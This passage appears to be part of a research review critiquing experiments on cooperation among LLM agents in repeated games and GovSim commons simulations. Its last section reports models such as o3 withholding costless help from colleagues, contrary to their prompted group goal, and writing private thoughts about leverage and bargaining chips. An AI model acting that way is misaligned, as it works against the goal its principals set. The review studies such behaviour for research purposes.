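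Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reason about the horizon and the opponent, and that this reasoning drives their choices. Gemini's shift is good evidence that it used the stated probability, but weaker evidence of calculation, because with these payoffs an agent would switch at the same threshold if it simply defected whenever the match would probably end after the current round. Raising R from 3 to 4 would distinguish calculation from this simple rule by lowering the threshold to 0.25. At δ = 0.4, self-interested players could then sustain cooperation, but an agent following the simple rule would still defect because each round would probably be the last.

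The rest of the evidence comes from the models' written rationales. The models were asked to reason before each move, and they produced 31,949 rationales across the tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models code a random tenth of these for any mention of the horizon and any hypothesis about the opponent. The two coders agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79), but they coded only what the rationales mentioned. The prompt supplied both the probability of the game ending and the opponent's past moves, so a model could mention them without using them well.

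Payne and Alloui-Cros print one rationale that a coder would record as attending to the horizon and the opponent, although it misjudges both. On the fourth move of a match with a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, that the possible ending favoured short-term gains, and that it would defect. But cooperation is sustainable when the chance of continuing is 75 per cent (δ = 0.75). The opponent was also playing a generous version of tit-for-tat, which defects only after its partner has defected, so both of its defections were replies to Gemini's own.

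### How much of the past an agent sees

A player can reward or punish only the past moves it can see, and seeing the previous round is enough to play tit-for-tat. Seeing more rounds gives a self-interested player more information but no general reason to cooperate less.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see, from 0 to 80. Copies of seven open models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a Trust Game and a Traveler's Dilemma for up to 500 rounds. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player profits by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The prompt told the agents there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and asked them to aim for long-term reward. The table shows cooperation rates in per cent for five of the 28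 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

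Reciprocity predicts the rise in cooperation from zero to two rounds of history, but not the later collapse. Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed", but they include every combination that failed to stay at or above 95 per cent. One of these is Mistral-7B in the Trust Game, which lost only 3 points between two rounds of history and 80. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost always once they could see any history.

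A longer record of past rounds can reduce cooperation even if the agent's rule never changes. Suppose each player defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, and its partner refuses to cooperate while the record shows any defection. A two-round record contains a mistake about 2 per cent of the time and an 80-round record about 55 per cent, before counting any retaliation.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the record mattered or only its length. They kept the record in the Trust Game at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, which rules out prompt length as the whole explanation. The result doesn't distinguish reasoning from imitation, since a sensible player should trust a partner with a good record, and a model that continues whatever pattern it sees would also cooperate. A record in which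 the partner always cooperated and the agent always defected would distinguish the two, because an agent that reciprocates should start cooperating, while one that repeats its own past moves should keep defecting.

Mixed groups combined agents that saw two rounds of history with agents that saw 80. In the Trust Game, the short-memory Llama-4-Scout agent cooperated 28 points more often than its long-memory partner. In the public goods game, a short-memory GPT-OSS-20B agent cooperated 33 points more often than its two long-memory partners. Removing the agents' written reasoning also generally reduced the decline in cooperation.

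Liu and colleagues trace the collapse to a loss of forward-looking thought. At 80 rounds, forward-looking words made up 50.4 per cent of the terms they tracked in the stable combinations and 34.0 per cent in the cursed ones. They then trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. After training, its cooperation rate at 80 rounds rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent in that game, from 35 to 100 per cent in the Trust Game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the Traveler's Dilemma.

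The effect carried over to other games, so the model probably did not learn only an action label. But 98 per cent of the selected reasoning texts ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught the model to cooperate without changing its foresight. Two copies that always cooperate would produce the same scores. It would help test this to play the trained model against a program that always defects, and to train another copy on equally cooperative texts without the forward-looking language.

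### New rules around the same dilemma

Experimenters can also keep the basic game and add an institution that makes cooperation worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues did this in *CoopEval* with six models and four games: a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a public goods game, a Trust Game and a Traveler's Dilemma. The models were told to maximise their own points. In single-round play, all of them except GPT-4o almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering.

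Four institutions changed what that instruction implied. Under repetition, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but players could see a partner's past behaviour and, in a fuller version, the behaviour of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on their actions. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

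A contract can remove the dilemma. If a defector must pay a cooperating partner 2 points, a player in this Prisoner's Dilemma earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the partner does. Players can also be allowed to delegate their move to a mediator, which cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 points instead of 1 when the partner also delegates.

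Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Institution | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.801 |

These models had no general habit of cooperating, so the increase is hard to attribute to agreeableness. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the institutions can sustain full cooperation between self-interested players, although repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round, and the result for the simpler reputation record uses a weaker notion of equilibrium. The large differences in score therefore depend on how well the models could use each institution. Scores were highest where a good proposal leaves players little to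 foresee. A player facing the contract above, for example, only has to compare 2 points with 1.

GPT-4o did badly even there. In some answers it identified delegating as the dominant choice, then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". It had cooperated about half the time in most of the single-round games, where cooperating lowered its score, so randomness explains its play better than kindness does.

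Raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.8 or 0.9 did not change cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4 was similarly unaffected by the horizon in Akata and colleagues' experiments, but here the result is compatible with reasoning, because all three values are above 0.5, the threshold for sustaining cooperation with these payoffs. Testing a value below the threshold, such as 0.3, would have been more informative.

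In the reputation experiments, cooperation rose when the chance of another round fell, although a shorter future should weaken the incentive to cooperate. The models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. An agent that understood why reputation sustains cooperation would favor the cooperative partner, or at least treat the two alike. Perhaps the models handled repetition better because the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a more familiar subject than indirect reciprocity among strangers.

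Adding the institutions also changed the prompt. A paragraph about mediators or binding agreements may suggest that the experimenter wants cooperation. Sham versions, such as a contract that transfers nothing or a mediator that always defects, would control for this. If cooperation rose under the sham versions too, the description would account for some of the effect.

### When the partner decides the same way

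Two copies of one model may well make the same choice, and decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this gives either copy a reason to cooperate. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter. One player's move doesn't change the other's, so a player earns more by defecting whatever its partner does, however similar they are. Under evidential decision theory, a player's choice is also evidence about its partner's. A player that cooperates can infer that a similar partner has probably cooperated too, so it expects a better result than if it had defected.

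Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability p. On the evidential view, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above 0.75.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different model. Two players share a strategy, and if one departs from it, the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps the original strategy. If both are cooperating, a player who switches to defection expects a payoff of b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b instead of 2. If both are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation expects 2b instead of 1. When b exceeds 0.5, the first switch lowers the player's expected payoff and the second raises it, so only mutual cooperation is stable.

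Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent before a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten runs at each level. Without the score, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, first reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time when the score was 80 per cent, but never when it was 100.

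GPT-5.4 mini's behavior did not change, which is what causal decision theory recommends, although it could look like a failure to respond to incentives. The six models that switched acted as evidential decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior fits neither theory. Researchers have to specify which theory they are using to predict behavior before they judge a model on this test.

The six models switch near the calculated thresholds, and Kundu and colleagues report that behaviour adapted quite predictably when they changed the payoffs, and more predictably with greater reasoning effort. Other results suggest a cruder process. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities. Similarity also increased cooperation much less in the three-player public goods game, although the calculated threshold there is again 0.5. Gemini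 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

In another test, the prompt named the source of the score, such as moral questions, a science exam or random coin tosses. Agreement on coin tosses does not help predict how a partner will play. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated when the score was high, whatever its source. The models that ignored the source may have calculated correctly but used a score they should have rejected.

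Models might also cooperate more with similar partners because they favour their own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* by separating shared identity from correlated choices. Across more than 200,000 decisions, seven models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. Cooperation depended on whether the partner would decide the same way. An evidential reasoner should treat the two partners alike because the expected payoffs are identical, whereas an agent loyal to its own kind would have favoured the copy.

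In the same study, an identical instruction to be rational moved different model families in opposite directions, so findings about one family may not hold for others. After observing a model in five to ten scenarios, Za and colleagues could still predict about half the variation in its behaviour in new ones (R² = 0.51 on average). This doesn't show that the model reasons, because fixed habits would also make its behaviour predictable.

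### Telling a rule of thumb from a calculation

A model needs very little reasoning to respond in the right direction when the incentives, horizon or partner change. It could have learned sound rules such as "defect when the game is nearly over", "contribute when the multiplier is large" and "cooperate with someone like yourself" from ordinary text. Such rules give the direction of a change, but seldom the point at which a choice should change or how that point should move when another number in the prompt changes.

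The size of a response is therefore informative only when theory predicts it. Gemini's 75-point fall is among the largest in this literature, but it occurred near the single-round game, where the textbook answer is to defect. A smaller shift between δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.55 would be more informative, especially if it disappeared when new payoffs moved the threshold out of that range.

Novel situations are useful tests because models may remember answers to familiar ones. Graded similarity scores are less familiar than repeated games, so Kundu and colleagues' finding that behaviour followed the payoffs is some of the better evidence for calculation. It would be stronger if the models had also rejected the coin tosses. An experimenter could state a similarity of 70 per cent from a relevant source, define it as the probability that the partner makes the same choice, and change only R. With T =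 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation has the higher expected payoff on the evidential view when R is above about 2.3. An agent that calculates this way should switch between R = 2.2 and R = 2.4, while one that merely trusts similar partners has no reason to switch there.

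## Group simulations with conversation, hints and rules removed

In a two-player game, an agent has little information besides the payoffs and its partner's moves. Group simulations add conversation, written memories, advice and sometimes laws, any of which could be why the agents cooperate. Researchers therefore remove or change one part at a time.

Much of this work uses GovSim (the Governance of the Commons Simulation), which tests whether groups of agents can share a resource without exhausting it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024).

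### One month in GovSim

In the basic version, five copies of one model play fishermen who share a lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the software removes all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the software shares out the fish at random, ton by ton.
2. A mayor announces how much each agent caught.
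3. The agents talk in a group chat. Each then writes down anything from the chat that matters for its plans, and the software copies these notes into later prompts.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

The lake collapses permanently if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a group survives if its lake lasts 12 months. Each agent is prompted to maximise its own income over many months.

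If the lake holds h tons and the group catches x, next month's stock is 2(h − x), up to 100. The stock does not shrink as long as the group catches no more than half of it (x ≤ h/2). A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, while a lake that has fallen to 60 tons can supply 30, or 6 per agent.

An agent gains by catching slightly more than its share. If four agents catch 10 tons each and the fifth catches 11, 49 tons remain and grow to 98. To fill the lake again, the group has to catch 48 tons the next month instead of 50. If the agents split that cut equally, each catches 0.4 tons less, so the greedy agent is 0.6 tons ahead and the others are 0.4 behind. But an agent loses by emptying the lake, at least if the others show restraint. If it took all 60 tons the others had left in the first month, it would end with 60, whereas it would end with 120 by catching 10 a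 month for a year.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times each as a fishery, a pasture where shepherds graze sheep, and a river that factories pollute. The arithmetic is the same in all three. GPT-4o did best and survived in 8 of the 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus survived in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main results never survived a year, and usually lost the resource in the first month or two.

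One bad month can end the game, so even rare mistakes can produce a low survival rate. A group with a 5 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake each month would survive the year 54 per cent of the time (0.95¹²), which is about GPT-4o's rate.

### Greed or bad arithmetic

Confused agents can appear greedy in GovSim, although they can appear generous in a public goods game. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery simulation and added several models, including GPT-4o-mini. In the first month, the five GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake by splitting its 100 tons of fish equally, 20 tons each, without accounting for regrowth.

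Piatti and colleagues looked for such confusion with four tests of 150 problems each. The models had to work out what happens under the rules, choose a sustainable catch on their own, calculate the sustainable limit on the stated assumption that everyone catches the same amount, and calculate it without that assumption. Scores on these tests accounted for 69, 92, 76 and 82 per cent, respectively, of the differences between models in survival time. In the second test, the models chose a sustainable catch at most 30 per cent of the time.

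These results suggest that many groups collapsed because the agents could not do the arithmetic. They are weaker evidence about which skill matters, because a more capable model tends to do better on every test. With most models, the groups also collapsed almost at once, so a few strong models largely determine the correlations. The test with the highest correlation is also the one most like the game, so its correlation explains little about why a model succeeds.

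### What the universalization hint supplies

Universalization means judging whether an action is moral by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues added it to the game with one sentence in each agent's memory: "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". The software replaced F with the current sustainable catch per agent, which is 10 tons in a full lake. On average, the sentence increased survival by 4 months and each agent's total catch by 29 units.

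An agent that reads this sentence doesn't need to work out what would happen if everybody acted alike, because the sentence includes both the answer and the limit. The agent only has to stay at or below F. It could do so because it accepts the limit or because it reuses a number it has just read, and neither requires understanding regrowth.

Curvo and colleagues tested the hint again in the fishery, running each original model three times per setting. The table shows the average number of months survived.

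| Model | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and 13B | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B and 70B | 2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |

This confirms that the largest of the original models could sustain the fishery without help and that the hint helped many weaker ones do so. Curvo and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without conversation.

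The hint affected models differently. GPT-4o-mini agents caught 20 tons in a single month without the hint and 10 tons every month with it, so the hint corrected how much they caught. GPT-4o agents survived either way, but caught only about 6 tons a month without the hint and 9.7 with it. They were already holding back, and learned from the hint how much they could safely take.

Three variants would separate the effect of the moral principle from that of the number. The first would prompt the agent to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, without giving a figure. The second would state the sustainable catch without mentioning anyone else. The third would give a false limit, such as 15 tons in a full lake. An agent that checked this limit against the rules would catch less than 15 tons, because five catches of that size would leave 25 tons, which would grow to only 50.

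### Removing the conversation

Piatti and colleagues also removed the conversation for the four models that had survived in more than 10 per cent of runs. They write in their introduction that communication led to 21 per cent less overuse, and in a later section that agents without it overuse the resource by 22 per cent. They define overuse as the share of choices above the sustainable limit, which averaged about 24 per cent in these four models when they could talk. The later wording could mean a rise of 22 per cent, to about 29 per cent, or a rise of 22 percentage points, to about 46 per cent.

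Conversation can't explain why these groups got through the first month, because the agents talk only after the first harvest. If a group empties the lake in that harvest, it has no later harvest in which talking could help.

Removing the chat also removes the notes that agents write after it, which give them an extra chance to think about the next month. It may also remove the announcement of catches, since the mayor speaks in the chat. The 21 per cent could therefore reflect the combined effect of messages, notes and information about the others' behaviour.

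Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the messages by purpose. It labelled 54 per cent as negotiation, 45 per cent as information and 1 per cent as concerning relations between agents, such as excuses and punishment. One of the researchers checked 100 messages and agreed with 72 per cent of the labels. A message labelled as negotiation may have had no effect on anyone's catch.

Curvo and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini agents with DeepSeek-V3 agents, which sustain the fishery in groups of their own. The GPT-4o-mini agents overfished in the first month, before any chat, and caught less after the DeepSeek agents proposed a limit. With one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, every run lasted the year. With two, one run in three did, and with three or four the fishery collapsed almost immediately.

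In one of these chats, a DeepSeek agent proposes a catch of 10 tons each after remarking that a GPT-4o-mini agent, which caught 20, has overfished. The GPT-4o-mini agent agrees. But if the other four agents had caught 10 tons each, the lake would have regrown only to 80 tons, enough to sustain a catch of 8 tons per agent. At 10 tons each, the stock would fall to 60 and then to 20, and the agents would empty the lake a month later. Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents fished below the usual level when the stock required it. The conversation reduced the weaker agent's catch, but the group also needed members that kept checking the stock.

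In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents play for three months before a greedy newcomer joined them. They prompted the newcomer to maximise its own profit without regard for the others, and it had not seen the earlier months. Average survival fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months. The number of surviving groups fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. On a scale where 100 means equal catches, equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7.

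In one run, the newcomer fished heavily at first, then cut back over several months of discussion. Piatti and colleagues attribute this to the other agents' influence, but the newcomer could also have been responding to the shrinking stock. Adding the same newcomer to a group that could not talk would help distinguish these explanations.

### The same sums in another story

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without conversation or hints. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B played 50 games in each of the three stories, and could still see the stock and everyone's past catches. The table shows how long the resource lasted, as a percentage of 12 rounds, under three ways of prompting the agents to reason.

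| Prompt | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 46.5 | 21.3 | 11.7 |
| Predict the others, then respond | 63.3 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.0 | 72.0 | 84.5 |

With the plainest prompt, the resource lasted 5.6 rounds as a lake fishery, 2.6 as a pasture and 1.4 as a river, though an agent that reasons only from the stock and the catches should do equally well in all three stories. Piatti and colleagues also found that the fishery was easiest, and suggest that the other stories are harder because the agent must keep track of two quantities, such as grass and sheep. Recall of a textbook example is a less likely cause, because the agents did much worse with the pasture than with the fishery, even though an overgrazed pasture is the classic illustration of the tragedy of the commons.

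Yuan and colleagues also looked at why agents took too much in the first round of the pasture game. With the plainest prompt, agents that overharvested tended to take half the pool, because the other half would regrow to full capacity. That is the right choice for a single shepherd, but it fails when several make it. Agents that had to predict the others' behavior sometimes expected heavy grazing and tried to graze before the others could. This strategic reasoning made cooperation less likely.

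The Theory of Scene prompt instructs each agent to work out whether the group must divide the resource and which part belongs to its own role. Like the universalization hint, it supplies part of the solution, although it contains no number. Hiding the other agents' past catches lowered average survival only from 85.2 to 81.5 per cent, and the difference was not significant. These agents' restraint apparently did not depend much on seeing what their partners had caught.

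Even these groups could collapse because of a single mistake. In games of 120 rounds, half the pasture groups had collapsed by round 12. The agents usually divided only the sustainable half of the pool among themselves, but in the round that caused the collapse they divided all of it.

Formatting failures could also have protected the resource. When the software couldn't read an agent's answer, the agent waited, which presumably means it harvested nothing. Under one prompt, each agent in a group of 100 had to test hypotheses about all the others, and 48 per cent of decisions failed because the answers were too long or unreadable. Some of the restraint under that prompt may therefore have come from the waiting rule rather than the agents' choices.

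Curvo and colleagues changed the story further, to a shared house in which trash piles up and each agent decides how much to remove, at a loss to itself. They say the arithmetic is equivalent to the fishery's. Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, whose fishery had collapsed within two months, kept the house habitable for all 12 months. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. A simpler possibility is that these models tend to name large amounts, which would deplete the fishery but keep the house clean. Asking agents how much trash to leave, instead of how much to remove, would test this.

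### Laws and a sentence about duty

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write laws for the fishery as short Python programs and vote on them. A law could limit catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group. Each agent needed 7 tons a month and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings could not cover that.

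Rehm compared groups that could make laws with groups that could only talk, using 40 runs of each across eight models. When the lake could feed everyone, 75 per cent of the groups with laws lasted 12 months without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of those without. This difference is no longer significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21). When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, the rates were 2.5 per cent with laws and 0 per cent without.

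The groups facing scarcity often proposed laws that would remove members, then rejected those laws. To find out why, Rehm had models vote on one such law in separate calls, varying only the state of the lake, the agent to be removed and a short added note. These votes had no consequences, so they may differ from votes in a running game.

Agents given no note approved their own removal in 4 per cent of ballots when the lake could feed everyone and in 34 per cent when it could not. When food was short, a note about duty to the community raised approval to 91 per cent, and a note about self-interest cut it to 2.5 per cent.

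The wording shifted this vote by almost 90 points, but the duty note had very little effect when the lake could feed everyone, so that a sacrifice would have saved nobody. An agent that only reacted to an appeal to duty would have volunteered in both situations. The difference is some evidence that the agents considered whether leaving would help, even though the one-sentence note seems to have given them their aim.

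Agents' votes also depended on how the ballot presented the removal. In another set of replayed votes, agents approved a removal in 8 per cent of ballots when a preview named the victim, and in 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Two thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had noticed it. Some of the difference could be reasonable, because a removal that depends on a future crisis may never happen.

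### Friends, enemies and stated neutrality

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept GovSim's rules and conversation but added relationships between the agents to the system prompt. These described how favourably agents regarded one another, how far they trusted one another's statements, or how they responded to one another's proposals. Every agent saw all the relationships, which stayed the same throughout the game.

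Among groups of three, those with only positive relationships clearly scored higher on sustainability than those with only negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons (four models and three kinds of relationship). But positive relationships did not always improve scores compared with telling the agents nothing about relationships. In groups of five, they helped Llama-3.3-70B in several configurations, made little difference to GPT-4.1, and helped GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B in some configurations but hurt them in others.

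Three-agent groups told that their relationships were neutral scored lower than groups told nothing about their relationships in 11 of 12 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they share four baselines, one per model. If the effect is real, agents may assume by default that their partners are friendly, and the word "neutral" may correct that assumption. The added text also includes an instruction to consider relationships when deciding, which could distract agents from the lake.

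Like other framings, a positive relationship may reduce an agent's catch only because the agent expects its friends to catch less too. Researchers could test this by telling the agent exactly how much the others will catch.

Shen and colleagues used the same relationships in debates, where agents answer questions and then revise their answers after reading one another's. In one team answering multiple-choice questions, agents that responded positively to one another's proposals turned 76.9 per cent of initial disagreements into unanimous answers, compared with 33.8 per cent for agents that responded negatively. But only 58.4 per cent of those unanimous answers were correct, against 66.9 per cent for the agents that responded negatively. Friendly fishermen could likewise agree too readily to catch 10 tons each when the lake could supply only 8.

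### Telling the effects of conversation apart

Conversation could help a group in four ways. Agents can use it to share information, such as the sustainable catch, and to make commitments that they then keep. It can expose cheating, so that others can object. It can also set a polite tone that a language model continues in its next choice, whatever the stakes. The table shows which of these effects remain under five possible controls.

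| Control | Information | Commitment | Visible catches | Polite tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced catches, no messages | No | No | Yes | No |
| Friendly talk about the weather | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One number per agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Messages shuffled in from another group | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normal talk, hidden catches | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If agents who could talk only about the weather protected the lake as well as agents who talk normally, tone would be enough to explain the effect of conversation. Tone would be unnecessary if agents did as well by sending only a single number. Because that number could be both a calculation and a promise, another condition should have the software state the sustainable catch without any agent promising to respect it. Agents could also be shown messages from another group, which keep the usual subject and manner but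 contain promises from agents who are not fishing in this lake. GovSim already has a setting that hides the catches.

Agents that keep a promise may only be repeating a number from their notes. To test this, an experimenter could let a group agree to catch 10 tons each and then cut the stock to 60 tons. Agents that understand the agreement's purpose should reduce their catch to 6 tons, while agents that copy the earlier number will continue to catch 10.

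Yuan and colleagues' experiment fits the first row because their agents saw past catches but exchanged no messages. They did not run the same games with conversation, so how talking affects their model is unknown.

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) limited each message to one word, which is close to the numeric-only control. In a four-player Stag Hunt with four different models, cooperation rose from 0 per cent without messages to 96.7 per cent with them. In groups of two pairs from the same model families, it rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent.

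Agents can hardly argue or be polite in one word, so the messages probably worked by telling partners what each agent intended to do. That is enough in a Stag Hunt, where the players only need to trust one another. The study compared the one-word messages with silence, so it doesn't show whether the word had to be about the hunt. Replacing each partner's message with a random word would test this.

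Madmoun and Lahlou also allowed messages in a ten-round public goods game where players could pay to punish one another. When the pot multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. They attribute the lower payoff to the exploitation and punishment of agents who signalled cooperation. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised the contribution rate from 55 to 100 per cent. But if four players share the pot equally, each token then returns a full token to its contributor. This removes the social dilemma, so the result is weak evidence about whether talk can overcome a temptation to defect.

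Their closest equivalent to an irrelevant message was a set of generic lessons, such as advice to consider the options carefully, added to prompts after agents had played a series of training games. Agents given these lessons earned 251.1 tokens in the final game, while agents given strategic lessons that another model had written from the earlier games earned 153.6. Agents with no training games or lessons earned 211.7. The strategic content clearly mattered, but either the practice or the generic text may have helped the agents with generic lessons do better than those with none.

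## What agents write before they act

Besides sending messages, many agents write text that no other agent reads, such as a plan, a private thought or a reason for the next move. Researchers treat this text as evidence of why an agent cooperates. They can read it, switch it on or off, or edit it and check whether the agent's choices change. Reading it is easiest, but what the agent wrote may not be what produced its choice.

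### Withholding help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game in which agents can help one another without giving anything up. Ten copies of a model play colleagues at a company for 20 rounds. Each starts with a share of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, and a sender keeps its own copy. An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, but all are prompted to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.

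The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task once it is complete. Each task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in a game. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

An agent that defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma may have understood the game perfectly, because defecting raises its own payoff. In this game, by contrast, sending a piece helps the group and doesn't reduce the sender's revenue. A group that does badly has therefore either failed to pursue the goal it was given or failed to carry out the work.

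To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. The table shows each group's output as a percentage of the program's.

| Model | Nothing automated | Software makes all requests | Software answers all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
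| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

When the software answered every request, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did nearly as well as the program. When they had to answer requests themselves, they produced less than 20 per cent of the program's output. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models withhold information, while GPT-4.1-mini mostly fails at the work itself.

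Withholding may not explain the whole shortfall. When the software made all the requests, o3 submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which it already had every piece, and o3-mini submitted 61 per cent. Both submitted all such tasks when the software answered the requests. Failing to submit a task that is ready isn't withholding, so the many incoming requests may have overwhelmed these models. That would also explain why o3-mini did much worse with automated requests than with no automation.

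Incentives may also matter indirectly, because an agent that expects others to help only in return could gain by holding its pieces back until they help. Giving senders a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 to 100 tasks. Stating the best policy in the prompt raised output only to 63. GPT-5-mini improved more with the policy than with the bonus.

### Private thoughts about bargaining

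Each answer in this game included a field for private thoughts. Yadav and colleagues collected 8,807 of these from 45 runs and searched them for set phrases. They classed a thought as "hard defection" if it mentioned withholding or leverage, or put the agent's own tasks first. That label applied to 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

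o3 and GPT-5-mini also wrote as if they were in a market, although the game has none. They used 27.1 and 14.1 trading terms per 1,000 words, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of o3's thoughts calls a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

Yadav and colleagues take these thoughts as confirmation that the models understood the game and chose to withhold information. But in one thought they quote, o3 seems to misunderstand the game. It plans to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although a sender keeps whatever it sends. The printed instructions tell agents to "transfer" information and do not mention that they keep a copy. o3 may therefore have believed that it would lose whatever it sent, at least until it noticed that the pieces stayed on its list. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that senders keep a copy would test this explanation.

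A researcher who read only the thoughts would also have misjudged o3-mini, one of the three models, and grouped it with the cooperative models. With automated requests, it did about as badly as o3, yet only 0.1 per cent of its thoughts counted as hard defection.

The order of thoughts and actions in the answer may be partly responsible. Yadav and colleagues describe the thoughts as reasoning that comes before the actions, but their template puts the actions first. The thoughts therefore couldn't guide the actions in the same answer, though they could influence later rounds because the software copied them into new prompts. Reasoning models such as o3 also produce a separate chain of thought before answering, and the private thoughts don't include it.

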